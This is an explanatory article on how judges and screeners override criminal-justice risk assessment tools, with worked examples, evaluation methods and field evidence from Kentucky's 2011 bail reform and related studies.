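# How people override risk assessment tools: field evidence from Kentucky, Virginia and Allegheny County

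## Risk tools, the people who can overrule them, and how their effects are measured

A risk assessment tool is a formula or statistical model that scores a person or case for the chance of a later event, such as a new arrest, a missed court date or a child's removal from home. Courts in the United States use these tools in bail, sentencing and parole decisions, and some child protection agencies use them to sort reports of maltreatment. A 2020 survey by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, cited in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), found that every state's criminal justice system uses at least one such tool.

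Risk assessment tools rarely make the final decision. A judge or call screener reads the tool's output along with the rest of the file and may disregard it, so a tool can predict fairly well and still change little, or have effects its designers didn't intend. Much of the field evidence comes from Kentucky, where judges set bail; Virginia, where judges sentence people for nonviolent felonies; and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate.

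### One case, from the file to the decision

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes most of the tools in American courts as simple weighted checklists. Developers use past cases to measure how strongly each recorded fact is associated with later offending, and assign points accordingly. A person's risk score is the sum of their points. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool used statewide in Kentucky and three other states, works this way, with nine factors covering age, criminal history, the current offence and past court appearance. Its developers drew on about 750,000 cases, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page from APPR, which helps courts adopt the tool.

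Kentucky used an earlier checklist of its own, with twelve yes-or-no questions, from March 2011 to mid-2013. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the points for each answer. For example, a hypothetical defendant charged with a low-level felony has a verified local address and has lived in the area for years (0 points), but cannot show a sufficient means of support (1). He has another case pending (7), once missed a court date in a misdemeanour case (2), and has a misdemeanour conviction (2). His other answers add no points, so he scores 12 out of a possible 24.

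Kentucky rated scores of 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, so this man is rated moderate. If the officer who interviewed him had also recorded a history of drug or alcohol abuse, the man would have scored two points more and been rated high.

According to Albright, a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant in jail, calculated the risk score, and telephoned a judge within 24 hours of booking. The officer described the defendant and the alleged incident and could pass on the risk level, but the judge did not hear the score itself, such as the 12 points in our example. The judge then set bail within a few minutes. Until June 2011, the risk level came with no official recommendation. A state law then recommended non-financial release (release before trial without having to pay money) for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high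 risk. A judge could still set money bail for the man with 12 points by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

The law added a recommendation without changing the prediction. The risk score is a prediction, or more exactly a ranking. A person with 12 points is ranked as a higher risk than a person with 8, but the risk levels have no stated probabilities. A recommendation is the action that policy assigns to a range of scores, and the same ranking is compatible with many recommendations. Kentucky's legislature set the cutoff for recommending release at 14. By Albright's calculation, a cutoff of 4 would have matched how often judges were already granting release without money bail. Under that cutoff, a person with 12 points would not have been recommended for release.

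The Public Safety Assessment itself produces scores but no advice on release or detention. Local officials draw up a separate grid that matches scores to conditions of release. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains why a score alone may not be enough to set those conditions. Someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, so many places add separate guidance for such charges. The guide also advises them to keep exceptions few, since too many "may overshadow the rule".

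Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, express the distinction in symbols. X stands for the recorded facts about a defendant, a(X) for the risk score, and s for the cut-off. The tool recommends release if a(X) ≤ s and detention otherwise. The statistician supplies a, the policymaker sets s, and a judge may disagree with either.

An override is a decision that differs from the recommendation. Some recommendations are defaults, which take effect unless someone acts to override them. Adherence is the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation.

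A judge can often agree with a risk tool's recommendations without being much influenced by them. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the judge received the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation in some cases but not in others. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge saw it and 69.9% of the time when the judge did not, so seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

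In the trial, the judge overrode 48% of the cash bail recommendations they saw (162 of 335), but only 11% of the recommendations for release on a signature, without a deposit (70 of 613). This is selective override, meaning that people depart from the tool more often for some kinds of case or person than for others. Random overrides would dilute a tool's effect, but selective ones can also change its direction, because people carry out one half of the policy and not the other.

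### Why people override

Suppose the judge sets bail at $5,000 for the man with 12 points and tells the officer "flight risk". The judge could have said this for several quite different reasons.

The judge may know something that the tool does not consider. A twelve-question tool leaves out most of what a court can learn about a person, including the details of the alleged offence, the strength of the evidence and what a victim has reported. In the large mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges receive a report with the risk scores and a description of the charges. In about 10% of cases, the report also notes an aggravating factor that the tool does not count, usually a perceived threat to the community. If such facts predict misconduct, overriding the tool because of them leads to better decisions than following it.

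The judge may also have a different aim from the tool. Two people can agree on how defendants rank by risk and still disagree about how much risk justifies jail. At sentencing, a judge may weigh punishment and blame as well as future crime. Stevenson and Doleac point to a long-standing practice of leniency towards young defendants, whom courts regard as less culpable even though they are more likely to reoffend. A tool that predicts only reoffending will rank those defendants near the top. A judge who is lenient with them may have predicted their risk correctly, but the decision will be recorded as a failure in an evaluation that counts only later crimes. Bail law is narrower. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges may consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so a difference of aims is harder to defend there, though it may still exist.

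Judges can also simply be wrong, sometimes because of bias. They may rely on a vivid detail that predicts nothing, or give a real warning sign far too much weight. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review experiments in which judges and jurors were swayed by irrelevant starting figures, neglected base rates and treated members of other groups less favourably. Extra information can therefore improve or worsen decisions, since an interview may help one judge spot a real danger but lead another to misread the person's demeanour.

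Finally, the judge may worry about being blamed for a visible mistake. If the man is released and commits a crime, everyone can see who let him out, but if he is kept in jail, nobody will find out that he would have behaved well. McKay notes the same imbalance in lending and mental health care, where only lenient mistakes come to light. This gives decision-makers a reason to be harsh even towards someone who is probably safe.

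These pressures can also lead people to follow a recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before the vote, judges up for re-election in competitive partisan contests became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges' decisions returned to normal soon after the election, a pattern that nothing about the defendants or the tool explains.

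Judges override risk tools for a mix of reasons, which are seldom clear from a single override but call for different remedies. Judges with good private information should keep the power to override, while those who misread defendants' demeanour might make better decisions without it. Judges who fear bad press may need protection from political blame more than a better prediction.

### Three ways of deciding, and a worked example

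An evaluation can compare decisions made by a person alone, by the tool alone, and by a person with the tool. What it measures depends on which two it compares.

- Person alone against tool alone: would the tool's ranking, strictly applied, beat unaided judgement? Researchers usually answer this with a policy simulation, a calculation from past records of what would have happened had the ranking decided the cases.
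- Person alone against person with tool: what did introducing the tool change? A legislature that has paid for one presumably wants to know this.
- Tool alone against person with tool: do the overrides help or do harm?

A standard validation study checks the scores against later events, which involves none of these comparisons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that answering one question does not settle the others, because a tool may predict well without outperforming judges, and may outperform judges without improving their decisions when they receive its advice. Albright would further divide the case of a judge who has the tool, since the judge may receive a prediction alone or with a recommendation, and the two can have different effects.

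A hypothetical example with 1,000 defendants, half low-risk and half high-risk, shows how much the answers can differ. If judges released everybody, 10% of the low-risk group and 30% of the high-risk group would commit misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. A tool classifies every defendant correctly, and the policy is to release the low-risk group and detain the high-risk group.

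Judges working alone release half of each group. There are 25 cases of misconduct among the 250 low-risk people they release and 75 among the 250 high-risk people, or 100 cases among 500 people.

If the court always follows the tool, it still releases 500 people, but all of them are low-risk, and misconduct falls to 50 cases. A policy simulation would therefore show misconduct cut in half without more people in jail.

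Now suppose the judges get the tool but keep their discretion. Following it every time would change 500 of their decisions, freeing 250 low-risk people they would have held and holding 250 high-risk people they would have freed. If they accept 40% of each kind of change, they release 350 low-risk people (35 cases) and 150 high-risk people (45 cases). That makes 500 releases and 80 cases, which is two-fifths of the gain expected from following the tool every time.

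The result is different again if judges override the tool selectively. Suppose they accept every recommendation to detain but ignore every recommendation to release someone they would have held. They then release 250 low-risk people and no one else, and 25 cases result.

| How the court decides | Released | Cases of misconduct | Misconduct among those released | Decisions that match the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
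| Judges alone | 500 | 100 | 20% | 50% |
| Full adherence | 500 | 50 | 10% | 100% |
| Judges accept 40% of the changes | 500 | 80 | 16% | 70% |
| Judges accept only the detention advice | 250 | 25 | 10% | 75% |

The last row has the fewest cases of misconduct, but the number of people detained has risen from 500 to 750. Reporting misconduct alone would make the reform look like a success. If the reform's purpose was to hold fewer people, it has backfired, even though adherence is higher than in the row above.

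The tool's accuracy is the same in every row of the table, so a validation study would report the same figure for each. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the probability that the tool ranks a randomly chosen person who would commit misconduct if free as riskier than a randomly chosen person who would not, with ties counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. This invented tool scores about 0.66, which is realistic. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools that found values from 0.64 to 0.73.

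Comparing rows with different numbers of releases confuses how many people the judges release with how well they choose them. Angelova and colleagues separate the two by comparing each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the tool would produce at the same release rate. By this measure, judges alone do 10 percentage points worse than the tool (20% against 10%), and judges who accept 40% of the changes do 6 points worse. Judges who accept only the detention advice match the tool, because it could do no better than 10% if it too released just 250 people. These judges disagree with the policy about how many people to release.

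The example assumes we know what every defendant would have done if released, which no court knows. Real records show misconduct only among the people whom judges released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score makes them look safer than they are if judges held them for good reasons that weren't recorded in the file. Any estimate of what the tool alone would have achieved has to address this problem.

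### Finding an effect in the records

To measure a tool's effect, researchers need to know what the same court would have done without it. A randomised trial like the one in Dane County shows this directly, because chance alone decides which cases get a recommendation. Such trials are rare in courts. More often, a legislature introduces a tool for everyone on a fixed date, and researchers have to find a comparison in court records.

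The simplest method is an interrupted time series, which follows a trend before and after the reform. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) recommend it in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* for measures that start at a clearly defined time. The researcher plots, for example, the monthly share of defendants who get non-financial release and extends the earlier trend past the start date. The estimated effect is the gap between that line and the actual share. The estimate is valid only if the old trend would have continued without the reform and nothing else important changed at the same time.

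Reforms often break that assumption because they change several things at once. Kentucky's 2011 law ran to about 150 pages, and another of its provisions directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. This changed the mix of defendants who reached a judge, so a raw before-and-after comparison would attribute some of the citation rule's effects to the bail recommendation. Albright therefore excludes the types of offence that the citation rule covered.

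A regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cut-off score, rather than cases before and after a date. Someone with 13 points on the Kentucky checklist poses nearly the same risk as someone with 14, but after June 2011 only the person with 13 had a recommendation of release. If judges treat the two very differently, the recommendation is a likely cause. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) explains that the comparison works so long as nobody can precisely control which side of the cut-off a case falls on.

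An officer who wanted to help a defendant with 14 points could leave out his history of drug abuse and bring the score down to 12. Stevenson and Doleac call this "gaming". In Virginia, they checked whether scores clustered on the favourable side of the cut-off and whether age or criminal record jumped there. They found no such jumps. The design also requires that only the recommendation change at the cut-off, but in Kentucky the label changed too, from "moderate" to "high".

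Even a clean discontinuity gives the effect only for people close to the cutoff, not for someone with 2 points or 20. Because the court uses the tool on both sides of the cutoff, the comparison shows whether a recommendation changes decisions, but not whether the court does better with the tool than it did before.

Difference-in-differences compares outcomes before and after a reform, and uses a group that the reform did not touch to account for other changes over the same period. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls it arguably the most popular design of its kind. Suppose the rate of non-financial release rises from 30% to 45% among defendants covered by a new recommendation, and from 15% to 18% among other defendants. The covered group gained 15 points, but 3 of those presumably came from whatever also affected the other group, so the estimated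 effect is 12 points.

The design's main assumption, known as parallel trends, is that without the reform the two groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together before the reform. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but still unproven. Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026), in *Are We in Control?*, tested such methods on simulated data and concluded that departures from the assumption often go undetected. The reform can also affect the comparison group. If judges take the lack of a recommendation as a warning sign, the reform changes how they treat uncovered defendants too, and subtracting that group's change will overstate or understate the reform's effect on covered defendants.

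Difference-in-differences estimates the average effect of a reform on everyone it covers, while regression discontinuity estimates the effect at a cut-off, so the two can give different results and both be right. If judges become more lenient with people below the cut-off and stricter with people above it, the overall detention rate can stay the same even though decisions jump sharply at the cut-off.

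## What simulations predicted before the field evidence arrived

Much of the early optimism about risk assessment tools came from policy simulations, which compare judges working alone with a tool working alone. The best known, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), estimated that releasing New York City defendants in order of predicted risk could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no rise in crime.

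In these headline figures, "crime" means a missed court date. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, so the model predicted that risk.

### The New York data and model

Kleinberg and colleagues studied 758,027 cases from arrests in New York City between late 2008 and late 2013 in which a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant before trial. They set aside about 200,000 of these for a final check and worked with the other 554,689. Judges released just under 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date.

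The model used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that fits many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs were the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including missed court dates. The researchers left out race and sex. They fitted the model on one set of released defendants and tested it on another, where its AUC was about 0.71. Ordinary pretrial checklists do about as well, so the large predicted gains did not depend on unusually accurate prediction.

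The simulations' predictions depended on how far judges' decisions were from the model's ranking. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then missed court. Judges also jailed many people with much lower scores.

### Why the jailed defendants are a problem

It's easy to count how many people a different policy would release, but the selective labels problem makes it hard to count how many of them would miss court. A small invented example shows how much the problem can matter.

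Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the records because all are 24 years old with one missed court date. In the courtroom, half of them seem responsible. The judge releases those 50 and jails the other 50. Of those released, 5 (10%) miss court. If the judge reads people well, perhaps 20 (40%) of those jailed would have missed court if released.

A researcher who has only the records sees that 10% of released defendants of this type missed court, and so predicts that releasing all 100 would lead to 10 missed appearances. The true number is 25. If the judge's impressions were worthless, though, the jailed defendants would also have missed court 10% of the time, and the prediction would be right. The records are the same in both cases, so the researcher can't tell from them whether the prediction is right.

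*Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) uses the same example of demeanour and warns that estimates may be "badly biased" if they ignore what judges saw but nobody recorded. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because we also can't observe what each additional jailed defendant would have done if released.

### Using lenient judges to check the strict ones

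Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of the problem by comparing judges, some of whom release far more people than others. In New York, the court's schedule largely determines which judge hears a case, so two judges who work the same kind of shift in the same borough should see similar defendants, even in characteristics that nobody records.

Imagine a lenient judge and a strict judge who each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge jails 10 and releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge jails 30 and releases 70, of whom 13 miss court. The method then works as follows:

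1. Take the 90 people whom the lenient judge released. The outcome is known for every one of them.
2. Rank these 90 by risk score.
3. On paper, jail the 20 with the highest scores. With the 10 people the lenient judge really jailed, that makes 30, the same number as the strict judge.
4. Count the missed appearances among the 70 who remain. If 9 of the 20 "jailed" on paper had missed court, 9 of the original 18 are left.

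There were 13 missed appearances when the strict judge jailed 30 people, compared with 9 when the lenient judge jailed 10 and the tool picked another 20. This comparison doesn't require guessing what any jailed person would have done if released.

In the real data, the researchers sorted judges into five groups by leniency. The strictest group jailed 22.3 percentage points more of its defendants than the most lenient group and had 30.7% fewer missed court dates. Choosing the extra people by risk score would have achieved the same reduction with 11.2 points more jailing, or a 49.8% reduction with the full 22.3 points. Across all four stricter groups, choosing by risk score would have required 48.2% as many extra jailings for the same result. Strict judges were jailing additional people from across the risk range, rather than the next riskiest people on the same list.

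This method is called contraction because it starts with a large group of released people and shrinks it. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls it a "heuristic" and develops a more formal alternative. Contraction has two main weaknesses. First, the simulated policy keeps the lenient judges' choices about whom to jail, so the comparison would unfairly favor the tool if lenient judges were better than strict ones at spotting danger that the records miss. Second, the method can test jailing more people than lenient judges do, but not releasing someone whom even a lenient judge would have held.

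To get their headline figures, Kleinberg and colleagues ranked all defendants by predicted risk and simulated releasing them from the lowest risk upwards, including some whom judges had jailed. They estimated the missing outcomes of jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records. At the judges' own release rate, missed court dates fell from 11.3 to 8.5 per 100 defendants, a 24.7% reduction. When missed court dates were held constant instead, the share of defendants in jail fell from about 26% to about 15%. The contraction results make these estimates more believable because they show a large gain without relying on estimated outcomes, but they do not confirm the exact numbers.

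### A rule with two questions

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, found that a simple rule could achieve most of the improvement over judges' decisions that a model with hundreds of branching rules achieves. They studied about 165,000 nonviolent cases from a large urban prosecutor's office between 2010 and 2015. Their rule used only two of the 64 recorded facts about each case and defendant, the defendant's age and past failures to appear.

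| Age | Points | Past failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31 to 50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

Under the rule, anyone with 3 points or fewer is released without money bail. That covers everyone who has never missed court, everyone over 30 who has missed it once, and everyone over 50 regardless of record. A judge could work it out mentally in a few seconds.

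The two-question rule would release an estimated 79% of defendants without bail, compared with the judges' 69%. Judges would set bail for a third fewer people, and the rate of missed appearances would fall from 13.3% to 13.0%. The rule performed almost identically to a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) using all 64 facts. For nearly every judge with at least 1,000 cases, some version of a statistical rule would have released more people and had fewer of them miss court.

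Jung and colleagues also explain why so little is lost by simplifying. They treat a simple rule's score as the full model's score plus random noise. If scores in each outcome group follow a normal distribution, then

AUC of the simple rule = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + γ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the full model's scores within each group. Across 21 public data sets on other subjects, such as credit and heart disease, simple rules with five inputs had an average γ of 0.22. With that much noise, a bail model with an AUC of 0.70 would drop only to about 0.68.

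The judges did worse than the rule mainly because they were inconsistent. Some released more than 90% of defendants without bail and others just 50%. Except among defendants who had never missed court, the safest group, the chance of release had little to do with estimated risk. Kleinberg and colleagues found something similar when they trained a second model to predict whom judges would release rather than who would miss court. Ranking defendants by its predictions gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. The model captures what judges usually do and leaves out what varies from case to case, so much of that variation was probably noise rather than private insight.

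If this is right, the possible gains come mostly from treating similar defendants alike, and a more sophisticated model would add little. Judges already see a defendant's age and court record, so a tool that only repeats this information may not add much either. The gains appear only if judges change whom they release and do so consistently.

### From a simulation to a policy

Several things have to be true before a court that adopts a tool can expect the simulated gains.

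One assumption is that the filled-in outcomes are about right. Jung and colleagues tested this by imagining a hidden trait, such as being sympathetic, that judges can see and researchers cannot. If the trait doubled a defendant's odds of release and doubled or halved the odds of missing court, the estimated rate of missed appearances typically moved by only half a percentage point. If it tripled the odds instead, the estimate moved by about one point. The researchers reasonably call their results robust, though half a point is more than the 0.3-point improvement they estimated. The finding that courts could release many more people with little increase in missed appearances is therefore much better supported than the finding that missed appearances would fall. Later work such as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) and *Identification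 and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops more general methods for cases where judges have private information and the data may support only a range of answers.

Simulations also depend on an assumption about what detention does. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the decision as a choice between jail and release, and assume that a jailed defendant cannot miss court. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that in practice the judge decides whether to set bail and how much, and the defendant then pays or doesn't. In Jung and colleagues' data, 45% of the people for whom judges set bail eventually got out, and about one in five of those missed court. They allow for this by modelling outcomes under bail separately. Neither simulation includes what happens after the case ends. If time in jail makes people lose their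 jobs and makes later offending more likely, a policy that jails fewer people has benefits that these estimates miss, and jailing someone with a high score may prevent less crime in the long run than it appears to.

A further assumption is that judges care only about the outcome the model predicts. A judge who worries more about violence might knowingly release a nonviolent defendant who is likely to miss court, and the simulation would count the release as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues called this problem "omitted-payoff bias" and tested the versions of it that their data allowed. They found that releasing people by their risk of missing court would also reduce every category of crime, including violent crime. To check whether the gains came at the expense of racial fairness, they required equal release rates for all racial groups, and missed court dates still fell by about 23%. They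 could get nearly the same reduction while lowering the share of Black and Hispanic people among those jailed.

These tests make it hard to argue that New York's judges were accepting more missed court dates in return for less violence or smaller racial disparities. But the tests covered only aims that could be measured in the data, so they could not rule out mercy towards a defendant with a sick parent, or a view that teenagers don't belong in jail. That view would matter a great deal under the two-question rule, which gives the youngest adults as many points as people who have missed court twice. Evidence from Virginia later showed that sentencing judges did have aims of this kind. Error also remains part of the explanation. In a later study of New York City's pretrial system, which The Jerusalem Post covered in 2024, Ashesh Rambachan of MIT found that a substantial share of judges make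 systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

The simulations' largest assumption is that courts always follow the ranking. No judge in either study saw a score. *Using statistical prediction (also called “machine learning”)* (2017), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, called a saving of around 40% plausible if a court has "no constraints and can really make the (prospectively) optimal decisions". Judges with discretion don't meet that condition. If New York's judges had accepted 40% of the changes in each direction, regardless of the details of the case, the 24.7% reduction would have shrunk to about 10%.

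Jung and colleagues noted that the law may require courts to allow overrides, that overrides can make decisions less accurate, and that earlier research suggested judges were not applying risk tools' recommendations consistently. They wanted courts to permit overrides in exceptional cases without losing the overall gain, but they could not tell from their data how often judges would consider a case exceptional.

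## Kentucky: judges set aside most release recommendations

The simulations assumed that courts would follow a tool's ranking. From June 2011, Kentucky law recommended release without cash bail for about nine in ten defendants but left judges free to disagree. Judges used this kind of release more often than before, but they still set aside most of the recommendations, and more than half of the initial increase had disappeared by 2016.

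### What House Bill 463 asked of judges

The recommendation came from House Bill 463, also called the Public Safety and Offender Accountability Act. The House passed the bill 97 to 2 and the Senate passed it 38 to 0 in February 2011, less than three weeks after its introduction, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 463* record. The US Department of Justice's Office of Justice Programs says the law was intended to improve public safety and the performance of the state's correctional system. It also says the law was expected to save $422 million over ten years and reduce the number of prisoners by about 3,000.

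Those savings were supposed to come from the whole act, which also changed drug penalties, parole and probation. In *Corrections Data Shows Positive Impact of HB 463*, Spalding (2016) reported that the effects on the state's inmate population and budget had been much smaller than projected. Spalding cited a January 2014 estimate of $34.3 million in total savings. If the forecast savings had accrued evenly, they would have reached roughly $100 million by then. The shortfall is weak evidence about bail, because most of the projected savings depended on what happened to people after conviction.

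*Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, provided that a court "shall order the defendant released" if the defendant posed a low risk of flight, was likely to appear for trial and was unlikely to endanger others. The court could release the defendant on their own recognizance, which is a signed promise to return, or on an unsecured bond, which the defendant pays only if they break its terms. The same rule applied to moderate-risk defendants, but the judge also had to consider extra conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug testing.

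The act made non-financial release the legal default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but the default was weak because nobody left jail under it until a judge had made a decision. Judges also had plenty of room to disagree with the risk assessment. The act required them to consider it when setting bail, but the release section did not define "low risk" by a score. Under an amended version from July 2012, *Pretrial release and bail options of verified and eligible defendant*, courts "shall consider the pretrial risk assessment" along with other factors listed elsewhere in the law. A judge could therefore consider a low rating, conclude that the defendant was dangerous anyway, and legally set cash bail.

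### What changed after June 2011

Megan Stevenson published the first large evaluation, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, in 2018. She used 1,030,732 criminal cases from 2009 to 2016 to track bail and its outcomes before and after the law took effect.

| Outcome | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Non-financial release, low risk | 35% | 57% |
| Non-financial release, moderate risk | 15% | 31% |
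| Non-financial release, high risk | 5% | 7% |
| Non-financial release, all defendants | 21% | 34% |
| Release within three days, all defendants | 63% | 67% |
| Failure to appear in court | 7.6% | 9.6% |
| Rearrest before trial | 7.3% | 8.0% |

Judges clearly responded to the law, even though they could set it aside. Non-financial release doubled among moderate-risk defendants and rose by 22 percentage points among low-risk defendants.

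Still, the change was small compared with what the law recommended. If judges had always followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have received non-financial release at their first bail hearing. In practice, 29% did. Even if all of them had been recommended for release, judges would have set aside about two-thirds of the recommendations.

Information that judges had and the tool lacked probably doesn't explain so many overrides. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, only about 10% of reports noted an aggravating factor that the tool left out. Kentucky's judges would have needed such information in most of the cases where the tool recommended release. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) also found that some judges followed the recommendations much more often than others. Some of that variation may reflect different defendants in different courts, but it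 also suggests that much depended on the judge.

A more likely explanation is that the legislature was willing to accept more risk than judges were. It set the cut-off at 14 points, whereas Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched existing practice. Judges could accept the tool's ranking and still think that a person with 12 points should pay to get out. In the Dane County trial, the judge overrode only 11% of the recommendations for release on a signature, but that judge agreed with the tool in most cases even without seeing it. A low rate of adherence may therefore reflect how far a policy is from local habits more than how much judges trust the tool's predictions.

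### Why bail terms changed more than releases

Non-financial release rose by 13 percentage points, but release within three days rose by only 4, mainly because non-financial release often replaced a low cash bail that the defendant would have paid anyway.

Kentucky banned commercial bail bonding in 1976, so defendants and their families put up the money themselves. The Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page gives the example of bail set at 10% of $500, for which the defendant pays $50. Suppose a judge set this bail before the reform for a man arrested for shoplifting, and his sister paid it the same evening. After the reform, the judge releases a similar man on his signature. The second man counts towards the rise in non-financial release, but both men were out within three days. A third man, whose bail is $5,000, stays in jail both before and after the reform if the judge overrides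 the recommendation to release him.

The share of defendants still in jail after three days fell from 37% to 33%, or by about a tenth, whereas the New York simulation had predicted that jailing could fall by about two-fifths with no increase in missed court dates. After the reform, 13 more defendants per hundred got non-financial release, but about 9 of them would have been out within three days anyway, assuming the reform kept nobody in jail who would otherwise have been out by then. The reform still helped those 9, because their families didn't have to pay bail and some of them probably got out hours or even a day or two sooner, which a three-day measure doesn't capture.

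In Kentucky, the rate of missed court dates rose from 7.6% to 9.6%. This increase is too large to have come only from the additional people released. There were four of them per hundred defendants, so at least 40% of them would have had to miss court to explain it all, whether the rates refer to all defendants or only to those released. Some of the increase may have come from people like the second man in the example, who would have been released under either system but no longer had $50 to lose. Others may have spent more time out of jail and so had more chances to miss a date.

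The additional releases could more easily explain the rise in rearrests, which was 0.7 percentage points. This would require a rearrest rate of a little under 20% among the additional people released, which is higher than average but not implausible for people whom judges would previously have held.

### How the change wore off

The increase in non-financial release did not last. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020). In under five years, by the beginning of 2016, the gain had shrunk from 13 percentage points to less than 6.5, although the law still recommended release for the same groups.

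A short trial can therefore overstate a tool's lasting effect. A six-month pilot starting in June 2011 would have measured the effect near its peak. A county that used the result to decide how many jail beds it needed would have planned for roughly twice the lasting change in bail terms, or more. Even a perfectly designed trial could have misled the county, because the effect was about to fade.

Stevenson's data show that judges returned to their old habits but cannot separate the possible reasons. The training and attention that came with the new law may have declined, as they tend to. Judges also see their mistakes only when they were too lenient, so experience could have made them more cautious even if the tool's predictions were as accurate as ever.

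Distrust of the original checklist is probably not the only explanation, because Kentucky replaced it in the middle of the period. In July 2013 the state switched to the Public Safety Assessment, which left out questions such as whether the defendant had a verified address or a sufficient means of support. The new tool also scored the risk of a missed court date separately from the risk of a new arrest. Yet two and a half years after the switch, most of the gain from 2011 had disappeared. Judges still had the same discretion and the same reasons to worry about releasing someone who then missed court or was arrested again.

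### Why early reports looked better

Early agency reports, such as Kentucky Pretrial Services' *Pretrial Reform in Kentucky* (2013), gave a more favourable picture. Stevenson found that the apparent success on rearrest in these reports came from comparing old cases with recent ones that were still open, in which defendants had had less time to be rearrested.

An example shows how large this error can be. Suppose every case lasts ten months, and 1 in 100 released defendants is rearrested each month, both before and after a reform. An agency pulls its records when the cases from after the reform are, on average, five months old.

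- Of 100 people released before the reform, whose cases have all finished, 10 have been rearrested.
- Of 100 people released after the reform, 5 have been rearrested so far.

The agency would report that rearrests had halved, even though nothing had changed. It could remove the difference by waiting another five months. It could also do so by counting only the rearrests in the first few months after each release, as long as every defendant had been free for at least that long.

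The same problem affects missed court dates, since a person whose case is still open may have several hearings to come. It is especially likely when an agency is under pressure to show results soon after a reform, because most of the new cases will still be open. In Stevenson's data, which cover a longer period, rearrests rose slightly after the law.

### Counties and the racial gap

White defendants gained more than Black defendants from the increase in non-financial release, so the racial gap widened after the law. Stevenson found that the gap widened because judges in mostly white rural counties changed their decisions more than judges in counties with larger Black populations. Critics often warn that risk assessment tools could widen racial gaps, but they usually cite a different cause, the tools' reliance on criminal records that may reflect unequal policing.

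In two invented counties, judges give non-financial release to 20% of defendants of each race before the reform. The rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and its judges raise the rate to 40% for both races. The urban county has 500 of each, and its judges raise the rate to only 25% for both races.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Both counties before the reform | 20% | 20% |
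| Rural county after the reform | 40% | 40% |
| Urban county after the reform | 25% | 25% |
| Both counties after the reform | 35% | 28% |

The two counties combined now have a gap of about 7 percentage points, although neither treats Black and white defendants differently. Once Stevenson accounted for the different regional trends, she found no effect of the law on racial disparities in detention.

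That result rules out one explanation for the gap, but Black defendants in Kentucky were still less likely than white defendants to benefit from the state's reform, because of where each group was likely to be arrested. In the two invented counties, persuading the urban judges to follow the recommendations as often as the rural ones would close the gap, while removing a question from the checklist would have no effect.

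Later work still found differences between counties, even though they used the same tool under the same state law. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* argued that where people live determines whether they stay in jail, and found that nearly 60% of cases in the state were subject to money bail.

### How much of the change came from the tool

Stevenson's estimates come from trends over time, with no formal comparison to another state or group of defendants. The evidence that the law had a real effect is strongest for the initial jump in non-financial release, because the jump came when the law began and was concentrated among the defendants for whom the law recommended release.

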